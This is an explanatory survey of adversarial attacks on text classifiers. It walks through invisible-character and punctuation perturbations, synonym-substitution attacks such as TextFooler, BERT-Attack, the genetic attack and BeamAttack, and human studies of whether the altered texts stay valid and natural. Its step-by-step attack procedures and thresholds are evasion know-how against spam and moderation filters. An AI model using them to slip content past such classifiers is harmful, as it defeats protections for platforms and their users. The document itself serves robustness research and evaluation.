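# Zero-word perturbations and word-substitution attacks on text classifiers: threat models and how perceptibility is judged

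## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and what imperceptible can mean

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text. Examples include spam filters, moderation tools for online comments, and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. An adversarial example is a text altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although the change matters little or not at all to a human reader. The idea comes from image recognition, where two pictures that look identical can receive different labels. It is harder to apply to text, because researchers disagree about what "looks identical" should mean for a sentence.

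Much of the research concerns word-substitution attacks, which replace some words of a text with near-synonyms. Other attacks, called zero-word perturbations, replace no words and change only characters, punctuation, emoji or invisible code points. In both cases, the model under attack is called the victim classifier.

### From characters to a label

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbered characters. The numbering standard, Unicode, has a number for every letter, punctuation mark and emoji, and for characters that are invisible on screen. For most language models, a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Every token in the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary has an integer, which the model uses to look up a vector (a list of real numbers) in a table (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025,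 *TokSuite*). The model then works only with these vectors.

To turn a language model into a classifier, researchers add a small layer, the classification head, and train the combined model on labelled texts. The head computes a score for each label, usually a probability, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. In symbols, F(x) = argmax P(y | x), where x is the text and y ranges over the possible labels. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier on sentences from film reviews, using BERT, a Google language model that is the one usually attacked in this literature. Their classifier labelled 92.3% of the development sentences correctly.

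The weak point is the vocabulary, which a tokenizer's designers derive from a large body of text, mostly by frequency. In byte-pair encoding, which GPT-2 and RoBERTa use according to Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a program repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair of symbols until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings, including misspelled words, stay split into several. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". A reader easily recognizes the intended word, but the model receives vectors for two tokens unrelated to youth.

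Two studies tested how much of the damage comes from the tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that were identical except for their tokenizers and gave them easy questions containing natural errors. With English spelling and grammar errors, the models lost an average of 11% of their accuracy relative to the clean questions. The model that reads raw bytes instead of word pieces lost only 4%, though one with an ordinary tokenizer lost 5%. Larger models did little better: models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer lost 26%, 26% and 22% across all kinds of alteration. Tang and colleagues tested a model that receives a picture of the text instead of tokens. It lost substantially less accuracy to typos than BERT did, although it started lower, at 85.9% on the film reviews.

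The third and more direct piece of evidence comes from *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026), which attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several named options. The paper compared sixteen ways of altering characters and found that the more an alteration increased the number of tokens, the larger the share of right answers the model generally lost (a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 in three versions of the model). Inserting an invisible zero-width space after every character made one version lose 72% of its right answers. A character that reverses the direction of writing, and barely changes the tokens, made the same version lose 2.6%. The texts were synthetic and the six versions of Laya share one underlying model, so the exact figures may not hold for other classifiers.

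Extra tokens are only part of the explanation, because a different input vector can be enough to cause an error. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models failed, even though both words are single tokens.

### A goal and four kinds of constraint

Unlike someone who makes a typo by accident, an attacker searches for the alteration that does the most harm, and needs a rule for when to stop. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that published attacks had no common rule and proposed one. Their rule applies to a text x that the classifier F labels correctly and an altered text x′. A goal function G(F, x′) is true if the attack has achieved its aim, and each of the constraints C₁ to Cₙ is a true-or-false test that compares x′ with x. The altered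 text is a successful adversarial example if the goal function and every constraint are true.

An attack's goal may be any wrong label (untargeted) or a particular wrong label (targeted). With only two labels, as in sorting film reviews, these goals are the same. The constraints are harder to define than the goal. Morris and colleagues divide them into four groups and illustrate a violation of each using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

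- **Meaning.** "A winter's day" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammar.** "Shall I compares thee" breaks this one, and the meaning survives.
- **Overlap.** The altered text must share most of its characters with the original. A version with "conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's" does not.
- **Non-suspicion.** The text must appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense, but Shakespeare never used "gonna", whose first recorded use dates from 1806.

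An attack does not have to meet all four. Attacks that misspell words do not preserve grammar, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences do not preserve overlap with the original text. Non-suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that would pass in a young child's homework can stand out in an academic paper.

Programs can test some of this. Edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, measures overlap. A grammar checker tests grammar, and a similarity score, a model's estimate of how close two texts are in meaning, serves as a proxy for the first constraint. To test non-suspicion, Morris and colleagues wanted human judges to look at a shuffled mix of original and altered texts and guess which ones a computer had altered. They also wanted people to judge whether the meaning was preserved, with an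 average rating of at least 4 on a five-point agreement scale. Asking people about every candidate text is impractical when an attack tries hundreds, so the search relies on programs, and people judge the results only afterwards, if at all.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an altered version that passes the constraints and gets a wrong label. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and the attack succeeds on 450 of those 900, the attack success rate is 50% and the classifier's accuracy under attack is 45%. The success rate excludes texts the classifier already got wrong because, as Khan and P point out, an attack cannot cause an error the model already makes.

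An attack's success rate means little unless its constraints are reported too, because loosening a constraint raises the rate without improving the attack. Morris and colleagues attributed the reported lead of one well-known word-substitution attack over another to looser constraints.

### One sentence, five changes

The table shows five ways to alter the short positive review "The doctor is a joy to watch." Attackers choose from alterations like these, but none is certain to change a classifier's label.

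| Change | Altered sentence | Words | Characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The physician is a joy to watch. | One replaced | Six letters give way to nine | The token for "doctor" goes, and "physician" brings its own |
| Misspelling | The doctro is a joy to watch. | One damaged, none replaced | Two letters trade places | "doctor" breaks into pieces |
| Punctuation mark | The doctor, is a joy to watch. | All intact | One comma more | Usually one more |
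| Emoji | The same sentence, followed by the flag of Japan | All intact | A space and the flag's two codes more | One or several more, depending on the tokenizer |
| Invisible character | The doctor is a joy to watch. (with a zero-width space after "doc") | All intact on the screen | One more | No change, or "doctor" breaks into pieces |

The last column depends heavily on the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues list how three tokenizers split the misspelling "doctro". Multilingual BERT's produces "doc" and "tro", GPT-4o's produces "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's produces "do", "ct" and "ro". All three have a token for "doctor", but none uses it for the misspelled word.

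BERT's tokenizer splits text at spaces and punctuation before matching it to the vocabulary, so the comma becomes its own token and "doctor" stays whole. The label can still change, because the model combines information from all positions. Other tokenizers can merge a punctuation mark with the letters beside it. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is normally one token but becomes ".as" and "sembly" when a full stop directly precedes it.

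The tokenizers differ more on the flag of Japan. GPT-2, GPT-4o and several others split it into two tokens, while Aya, a multilingual model, has a single token for it. Llama 3.2 encodes it as raw bytes, and multilingual BERT replaces it with a general "unknown" token. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* explains that WordPiece, BERT's method of splitting words, marks a whole word as unknown if any piece of it is missing from the vocabulary. An unfamiliar emoji attached to "joy" without a space would therefore remove the only word in the review that expresses praise.

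The invisible character is the perturbation, of the five, whose effect varies most between models. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer strips or normalises zero-width characters, so the model receives the original sentence and the attack has no effect. GPT-2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 keep them as tokens. A developer can also strip these characters before tokenization, and *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) treats such attacks mainly as a test of whether anyone cleaned the text.

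"Zero-word perturbation" has a broad and a strict sense. In the broad sense, it is any change that replaces no word with another, which covers every row of the table except the first. In the strict sense, each original word must also keep all its letters in order. "Doctro" fails this test. Replacing a Latin "o" in "doctor" with a Cyrillic "о" also fails, because it changes a letter even though the word looks the same. The comma, the emoji and the zero-width space all pass. The zero-width space keeps the six letters of "doctor" in order, but a program that searches the text for "doctor" will no longer find it.

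### Why a small distance is not enough

For images, the attacker's changes are easy to limit. An image x is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and the attacker adds a second list δ of small changes, so that x′ = x + δ. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) states the standard rule that the size of δ, ‖δ‖ₚ, may not exceed a fixed number ε. In one common version (p = ∞), no single pixel value may change by more than ε. The experimenter can make ε small enough that nobody sees the difference or changes their mind about what the picture shows, so a single limit meets both requirements.

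Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The smallest possible change is one character, which is enough to turn "now funny" into "not funny". According to *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), slight noise rarely changes how people perceive an image, whereas a slight change to a sentence can change its true label.

Edit distance does not solve the problem. In the review, changing "joy" to "bore" takes three single-character edits and turns the praise into a complaint. Changing "doctor" to "physician" takes eight and alters nothing that matters to the label. Any upper limit on edit distance that allows the second change also allows the first. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in practice, researchers limit edit distance when an attack changes characters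 and require a high similarity score when it changes words. A value on one of these measures cannot be converted into a value on the other.

Morris and colleagues gave a more basic reason for the difficulty: two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. This is true of the stored character codes, but two different texts can look identical on a given screen. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 control and format characters tested had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a data file. The paper also notes that some of these characters may be visible in certain browsers or editors.

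### Three things called imperceptible

Papers on text attacks often use the word "imperceptible", but they define it differently. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call an attack imperceptible if it doesn't change the label a human would give and doesn't make anyone suspect an attack. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, use the word for altered texts that look like the original or mean nearly the same thing. On their five-point scale, annotators give a text the top mark if they look carefully for five seconds and find no change in appearance, or no change in meaning. Because either is enough, "The physician is a joy to watch" could earn the top mark for keeping the original's meaning, even though anyone comparing the two texts would see the difference at once.

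Three separate terms are more useful than the single word "imperceptible". Visual identity means that the altered text looks the same on the screen as the original. The other two terms, validity and naturalness, come from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), which argues that an attack on a system that deals with people needs both. For a classifier, validity means that readers give the altered text the same label as the original. Naturalness means that readers think a person wrote the text and nobody tampered with it.

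The review about the doctor shows how validity, naturalness and visual similarity differ. "The doctor is a bore to watch" is natural but not valid, because the attacker has written a different review and a classifier that now labels it "negative" is right. "The doctor is a gladness to observe" is valid, since it is still praise, but few readers would believe that a person wrote it that way. "The physician is a joy to watch" is both valid and natural, though it is not visually identical to the original. Readers can't notice the substitution without seeing the original, which they rarely do outside an experiment.

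An altered text that looks identical to the original is valid, because people who see the same marks will give the same label. But looking identical does not guarantee that the text seems natural. Suppose the reviewer had written, in shaky English, "The doctor are joy for watching." A copy with a zero-width space looks the same, so a reader who suspects that a machine altered one version will suspect both. A suspicion rate, the share of texts that readers call computer-altered, should therefore be reported with the false-alarm rate for unaltered texts.

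Validity also differs slightly from the meaning constraint of Morris and colleagues, because a substitution can change a sentence's meaning without changing its correct label. "The nurse is a joy to watch" has a different meaning from the original sentence about the film but still counts as positive. Morris and colleagues give an example of the reverse. In a task that sorts passages into modern and early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

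### The threat model

Which of the three an attack needs depends on the attacker, the target, and who will see the text. A threat model specifies these conditions. *DecisionRobust* (2026) defines its threat model by the attacker's objective, what the attacker may alter, how much access the attacker has to the model, and what must stay true of the altered text. Its attacks on text may edit only designated passages and must leave the instructions unchanged.

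Attackers can have three levels of access to a classifier. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, which show how strongly and in which direction each input number affects the error. HotFlip, an early attack that *destroR* (2025) describes, uses gradients to pick the letter or word swaps that raise the error most. With score-only access, the setting in *RTD-Guard* (2026), the attacker can send texts to the classifier and receives only the label and the confidence scores. If removing "joy" lowers the score for "positive" from 0.97 to 0.80, the attacker knows which word to work on. With label-only access, which the literature calls the hard-label setting, the attacker doesn't see the scores and so can't tell which failed attempts came close to changing the label. Many label-only attacks therefore start from a heavily altered text that already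 has the wrong label and work back towards the original. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) cites several label-only attacks, including LeapAttack, HQA-Attack and TextCheater. The term "black-box" covers both score-only and label-only access.

An attacker without white-box access has to send texts to the classifier, and each text sent is a query. The query budget is the number of queries allowed per attack. It matters because a company that runs a classifier can charge for queries, limit them or notice a flood of near-identical texts. Morris and colleagues compared two search methods on 1,000 film reviews under the same constraints. A greedy search, which settles one word at a time, succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews with an average of 77 queries per text. A genetic search, which keeps a population of candidates and recombines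 them, succeeded on 95.0% but averaged 3,226 queries, about 42 times as many.

Many threat models omit the reader or mention one only in passing. In some settings nobody reads the text. Khan and P, for example, assume that software acts on the model's answer without anyone looking at the input. The attacker then has no reader to deceive, so the altered text doesn't need to read naturally or look identical to the original. Validity still matters, because without it the model's answer may not be an error.

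In other settings, the text has to work on a recipient, such as the person who opens a message that got past a spam filter. That person may tolerate a good deal of oddness. Recipients can even be on the attacker's side. Morris and colleagues mention people who download an illegally shared PDF, know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and don't mind as long as they can read it. Researchers disagree about whether an attack has to go unnoticed by such readers.

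An inspector reads to catch tampering. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a website where a classifier and an attack detector monitor posts, and a human moderator checks whatever the detector flags and can see both programs' verdicts. The moderator therefore already has a reason to be suspicious, which the recipient of a message usually lacks. An editor that displays hidden characters would show the moderator the zero-width space in "doctor", but "physician" would still look like a word the post's writer chose.

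## TextFooler: replacing words with synonyms under similarity limits

TextFooler is a word-substitution attack that finds the words a classifier relies on most and replaces them with near-synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported that it cut BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Researchers still use it for comparison in 2026. The drop shows a weakness in BERT only if readers would still give the altered reviews their original labels. Jin and colleagues asked a few human judges about this and got reassuring results, but later researchers who worded the question differently and asked more people got much worse ones.

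### How the attack works

TextFooler works with score-only access. It begins by deleting each word of the text in turn. The importance of a word w is the drop that its deletion causes in the score for the correct label Y:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

Here X is the text, X∖w is the text without w, and F_Y is the classifier's score for Y. If deleting w changes the label from Y to another label Z, TextFooler adds the rise in the score for Z to w's importance. It then sorts the words by importance and drops stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when"), because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

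TextFooler starts with the most important word and looks for replacements in a table of word vectors. In most such tables, words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, so "good" and "bad" end up close together. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It takes up to 50 of the nearest words whose cosine with the original word is at least a set minimum.

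TextFooler filters this list twice. It first uses a part-of-speech tagger to remove every candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original sentence using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into one vector. It removes candidates that bring the cosine similarity between the two sentence vectors below a second minimum.

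TextFooler queries the classifier with each surviving version. If any version changes the label, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the score for the correct label and moves on to the next word. The search is greedy, so it never changes an earlier replacement.

### A worked example

The review "The doctor is a joy to watch" illustrates these steps. The scores and similarities are invented, but the limits come from the released software, which requires a similarity of at least 0.5 for words and 0.878 for sentences.

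Suppose the classifier gives the review a score of 0.97 for "positive". Deleting "joy" lowers the score to 0.80, so the importance of "joy" is 0.17. Deleting "watch" gives 0.91 and deleting "doctor" gives 0.95, so their importances are 0.06 and 0.02. TextFooler skips the other four words because they are stop words. It starts with "joy" and then tries "watch".

| Original word | Candidate | Word similarity | Sentence similarity | Score for "positive" | Result |
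|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | delight | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Passes, but hardly lowers the score |
| joy | gladness | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.62 | Kept |
| joy | enjoy | 0.64 | not computed | no query | Rejected as a verb |
| joy | frolic | 0.52 | 0.85 | no query | Rejected by the sentence filter |
| watch | observe | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.41 | Changes the label, chosen |
| watch | view | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.38 | Changes the label, but is less similar |

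The attack selects "gladness" over "delight", the better synonym, because "gladness" lowers the score more. It uses similarity to choose between candidates only once the label has changed, which is why it selects "observe", the more similar word, over "view". The result is "The doctor is a gladness to observe". The attack has replaced two of seven words and used twelve queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and four for the candidates.

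This sentence is valid but unnatural. The attack still counts as a success because the sentence has the right parts of speech and a high similarity score, and none of the filters tests for naturalness.

### The original results

Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier on five classification datasets, using 1,000 texts from each. On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% after TextFooler replaced an average of 6.1% of the words. On AG News, a set of short news items labelled by topic, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, but the attack replaced an average of 22.0% of the words. The accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, fell from 89.8% to 0.3% on IMDB.

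The ranking step accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. When the attack replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR, a dataset of one-sentence reviews, was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Removing the sentence filter lowered accuracy only a little further, to 6.2%, but made the replacements worse. In a remark about computer-animated faces, for example, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the filter and with "diction" when it didn't.

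For the human evaluation of 100 altered MR reviews, Jin and colleagues had two university-educated native English speakers complete each task. The judges labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered reviews, and the labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. They rated the grammar of the altered reviews at 4.01 out of 5, against 4.22 for the originals. They also marked each altered review as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), for an average of 0.91.

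The label comparison is decent evidence of validity, because the judges labelled each text without being told that it was altered. But there were only two judges, and the altered reviews came from the attack on the LSTM rather than on BERT. The judges were never asked whether a text looked tampered with. Jin and colleagues also described obvious errors. In one sentence pair, the attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in a description of a man showing ransom money to another man. In another, it changed a man who "is biking" to one who "is motorcycle".

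### The genetic attack and BERT-Attack

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the genetic attack that was TextFooler's main rival. It also draws synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, but searches with a population of 60 altered texts instead of improving a single one. To replace a word, the program takes its eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that a language model scores as most likely in context, and chooses the one that most raises the score for the wrong label. If none of the 60 texts gets the wrong label, the program breeds a new generation. Texts with higher scores for the wrong label are more likely to become parents. A child takes each word from one parent or the other at random, and the program then replaces one more word. The attack stops after 20 generations and can change at most 20% of the words.

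The genetic attack succeeded against an LSTM on 97% of 1,000 IMDB reviews. In one, it changed "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" and made four other replacements, which moved the classifier from 78.0% confidence in "negative" to 59.8% confidence in "positive". Alzantot and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers to label altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how different each pair of reviews was, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues called the average of 2.23 a small difference, though it is close to the middle of the scale.

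Unlike TextFooler, *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its candidate words from the original BERT, a masked language model trained to fill gaps in sentences, and uses them to attack a BERT classifier. It ranks words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with a mask symbol instead of deleting it. It then gives the complete, unmasked sentence to the language model and takes the words to which the model assigns the highest probability at the chosen position.

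Li and colleagues use the sentence "I like the cat" to explain why the chosen word stays visible at this stage. If the program hid "cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Keeping the word visible favours related words but doesn't guarantee synonyms. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the model doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, which fit the same gaps. They used a dictionary to remove antonyms, but only for sentiment classification. On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and used 454 queries per review instead of 1,134.

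*Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows TextFooler and BERT-Attack on the same sentence, which praises "a good film with a solid pedigree" in front of the camera and behind it. Each attack replaced five of the 17 words. TextFooler's changes included "good" to "better", "camera" to "camcorder" and "front" to "newsweek", which shows that a near neighbour in a table of word vectors can be a poor synonym. BERT-Attack's changes included "good film" to "fair positive", "front" to "after" and "camera" to "canvas".

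### What the similarity limits allow

The TextFooler paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but the limit in use is 0.5, according to Morris and colleagues, whose re-test is described below, and Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. In the worked example, a limit of 0.7 would have ruled out "observe" and "view", and the attack would have had to move on to "doctor" with the label still unchanged.

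The genetic attack limits distance instead of cosine, but there is an exact conversion. For two vectors u and v of length 1, with an angle θ between them:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

*TextAttack* (2020), a software library that lets researchers combine search methods and constraints, includes a version of the genetic attack that allows a squared distance of at most 0.5. This corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.75, or an angle of at most about 41 degrees. TextFooler's minimum cosine of 0.5 allows angles up to 60 degrees, so it accepts words that this version of the genetic attack would reject.

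| Attack | Candidates for each word | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 8 nearest words | 0.75 | None | Language model; at most 20% of words |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words | 0.5 | 0.878 | Same part of speech |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions of BERT | None | 0.2 | At most 40% of words |

TextFooler sets a minimum sentence similarity of 0.878, but Jin and colleagues reported an average similarity of only 0.65 between the original MR reviews and the altered versions that fooled BERT. On AG News the average was 0.57. This may be because the paper's pseudocode compares each new version with the text as altered so far, although the prose describes a comparison with the original. Each replacement may then lose a little similarity relative to the previous version, and these losses add up.

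Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a replacement when its word or sentence similarity score was higher. These scores are much less useful for misspelled words. It is also difficult to choose a minimum score, because a program can't do so without readers' judgments.

### Asking readers again

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten answers per example from crowd workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both below the required 4.

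Much of the difference from the earlier evaluations probably comes from the question asked. Jin and colleagues had asked whether two sentences were similar, and sentences that share most of their words look similar even when one changed word reverses the meaning. The mean of 3.28 also does not show how much the workers disagreed about what counts as the same meaning. On average, about five of the ten chose the most common of the five possible answers.

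Some of the examples are plainly invalid, because a reader might well agree with BERT's new label. In one MR review, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT switched from "negative" to "positive" with 99.8% confidence. In another, which called a story "powerful enough" to hold the audience, TextFooler changed "powerful" to "pompous", and BERT switched to "negative".

Morris and colleagues also ran their shuffled-mix test of suspicion, using only MR because its texts are short. Workers guessed correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They flagged 57.0% of the altered reviews, missing the other 43%, and wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples.

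Hauser and colleagues ran four attacks on BERT and had crowd workers judge individual replacements instead of whole texts. The workers saw each change inside a short fragment of text and rated how much they agreed that it preserved the meaning, on a seven-point scale. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 7% of BERT-Attack's scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree".

From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimated how many complete altered texts were acceptable. If q is the probability that one replacement is acceptable and p(i) is the probability that an attack makes i replacements, then

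P(all acceptable) = Σ p(i) · qⁱ

With q = 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of passing, one with two has about 6%, and one with four has about 0.3%. Averaged over the number of words TextFooler changed in its successful examples, this gives an estimated pass rate of about 4%. The formula wrongly treats replacements as independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high.

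The 4% is compatible with the 92% agreement on labels that Jin and colleagues found. Hauser and colleagues reject a text if even one replacement changes the meaning of the fragment it appears in, but a long review can contain several such changes and still be obviously positive.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, ran TextFooler against BERT and had annotators check whether each altered text kept its original label. On MR, 69% did, and on AG News, 80% did. The annotators rated the MR examples fairly similar to the originals, at 3.93 out of 5, even though almost a third had lost their label. Validity is therefore better than the strict count by Hauser and colleagues suggests, but well below the original 92%.

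### What happened under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then asked how TextFooler would perform if its limits matched human judgement. Crowd workers rated pairs of words, and the researchers used the ratings to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. They then generated texts at five sentence similarity limits between 0.95 and 0.99, collected ratings of those texts, and chose 0.98. This limit can't be compared directly with TextFooler's 0.878 because they used a different sentence encoder. They also used LanguageTool to reject any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. They kept the search procedure the same and called the resulting attack TFAdjusted.

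The table shows TextFooler's results against BERT and an ablation that removes one constraint at a time. Yelp is a set of business reviews.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
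| TFAdjusted without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The meaning ratings reached the required 4 on IMDB and MR and fell just short on Yelp. On MR, the workers' accuracy at spotting altered reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, so the changes were harder to notice but still noticeable. But the attack's success rate also fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset.

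The ablation shows that the word-similarity limit accounts for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeds as often as the original TextFooler, even with the strict sentence-similarity limit and the grammar checker. This is probably because one bad synonym in a 200-word review barely changes the vector of the whole text. The grammar checker blocks very few attacks that the similarity limits would have let through.

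The examples that survive are more convincing as classifier errors. In one, a review recommends skipping the film and buying the soundtrack instead. TFAdjusted changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which changed BERT's label but would not change how a reader understands the review.

Hauser and colleagues objected that a limit of 0.9 is too strict, because workers had accepted many replacements with lower scores. In the doctor example, a limit of 0.9 would prevent the attack from trying "delight" for "joy". The 13.9% success rate therefore leaves out some changes that readers would accept, and the 85.0% rate includes many that they would not.

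### A better search or looser limits?

The same distinction explains TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic attack. Jin and colleagues reported success rates of 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for the genetic attack against LSTMs on IMDB. On SNLI, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the rates against one classifier were 95.8% and 70.0%. But TextFooler used a different search and looser limits, so the comparison couldn't show which was responsible.

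Morris and colleagues compared the genetic and greedy searches under the same constraints. With TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of the MR reviews and the greedy search on 91.1%. With the strict limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's lead had therefore come from its looser limits. Its greedy search is faster, though, averaging 27 queries per text under the strict limits, compared with 4,432 for the genetic search.

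BERT-Attack depends even more on its loose limits. When Hauser and colleagues required its replacements to have a word similarity of at least 0.5, the same lenient minimum that TextFooler uses, BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News fell from 79.4% to 20.7%, because most of the words it had used to fool the classifier were too different from the originals. TextFooler's success rate with that minimum was 85.0%.

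### What a success rate measures

These results suggest that an attack's success rate depends on the constraints at least as much as on the classifier. One way to test this is to change one and hold the other fixed.

The accuracies that Jin and colleagues reported on MR imply that TextFooler, with its original limits, had a success rate of 96% against the LSTM and 87% against BERT. Replacing the older LSTM with BERT therefore lowered the rate by about ten points, while tightening the limits lowered the rate against BERT by 76 points.

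Training can affect the success rate much more than this comparison suggests. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on additional copies of its training texts with important words replaced by random neighbours, using the same word limit of 0.5. TextFooler's success rate then fell from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp and from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered texts. The limits were the same before and after, so the difference came from the classifier. Researchers can therefore use success rates to compare classifiers fairly, as long as the attack and its limits stay fixed. A single rate doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on altered texts that readers would accept.

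The figures from Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that quantity. They counted an attack as successful only if the sentence similarity exceeded 0.8, and TextFooler's success rate on MR was 72.4%. If 69% of the successful texts kept their label, TextFooler fooled BERT with valid altered versions of about half of the reviews. This is much less than the reported 86.6%, but still too high to suggest that the classifier is robust.

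Xu and colleagues also built an attack that replaces only one word, choosing the new word from a short list of words that are especially likely to change the classifier's prediction. It succeeded on 93.5% of the MR reviews, and annotators found that 93% of its examples kept their original label. Multiplying the two rates gives valid errors for about 87% of the reviews. The attack uses the classifier's gradients to draw up its list, an advantage TextFooler lacks. Still, the result is strong evidence against the claim in the title of Hauser and colleagues' paper. BERT resists most replacements that are close synonyms, but an attacker who only needs to preserve the original label has many other words to choose from.

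### BeamAttack and ZeroGAR

Newer attacks have higher success rates, but whether they preserve meaning remains unsettled. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended an attack that develops several partly altered texts at once. In one configuration, the program keeps the 60 most promising versions at each step and tries up to 80 replacements from a masked language model in each. It can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. Fazla and colleagues report a success rate of over 99%, though their detailed results range from 80% against BERT on rumour detection to 100% against all three classifiers on fact-checking.

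Human evaluators then examined a sample of the altered fact-checking texts, nearly all of which the program had produced to fool a classifier trained to resist attacks. They judged that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The attack's results on that task and classifier had an average automatic meaning score of 0.84 out of 1. In one case, the program replaced "together" with "pants" in the statement that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together".

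Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings to the masked language model, which proposes words that fit the context whether or not they mean the same thing, and suspect that deletions caused much of the nonsense. The search adds to the problem because it selects versions by their effect on the classifier and considers similarity only at the end, when it picks the closest of the successful versions. BeamAttack thus repeats BERT-Attack's pattern with a more thorough search, and the sample suggests that few of its successes on fact-checking are valid. The evaluators judged only one kind of text, though, so the share of valid successes may be higher on other kinds.

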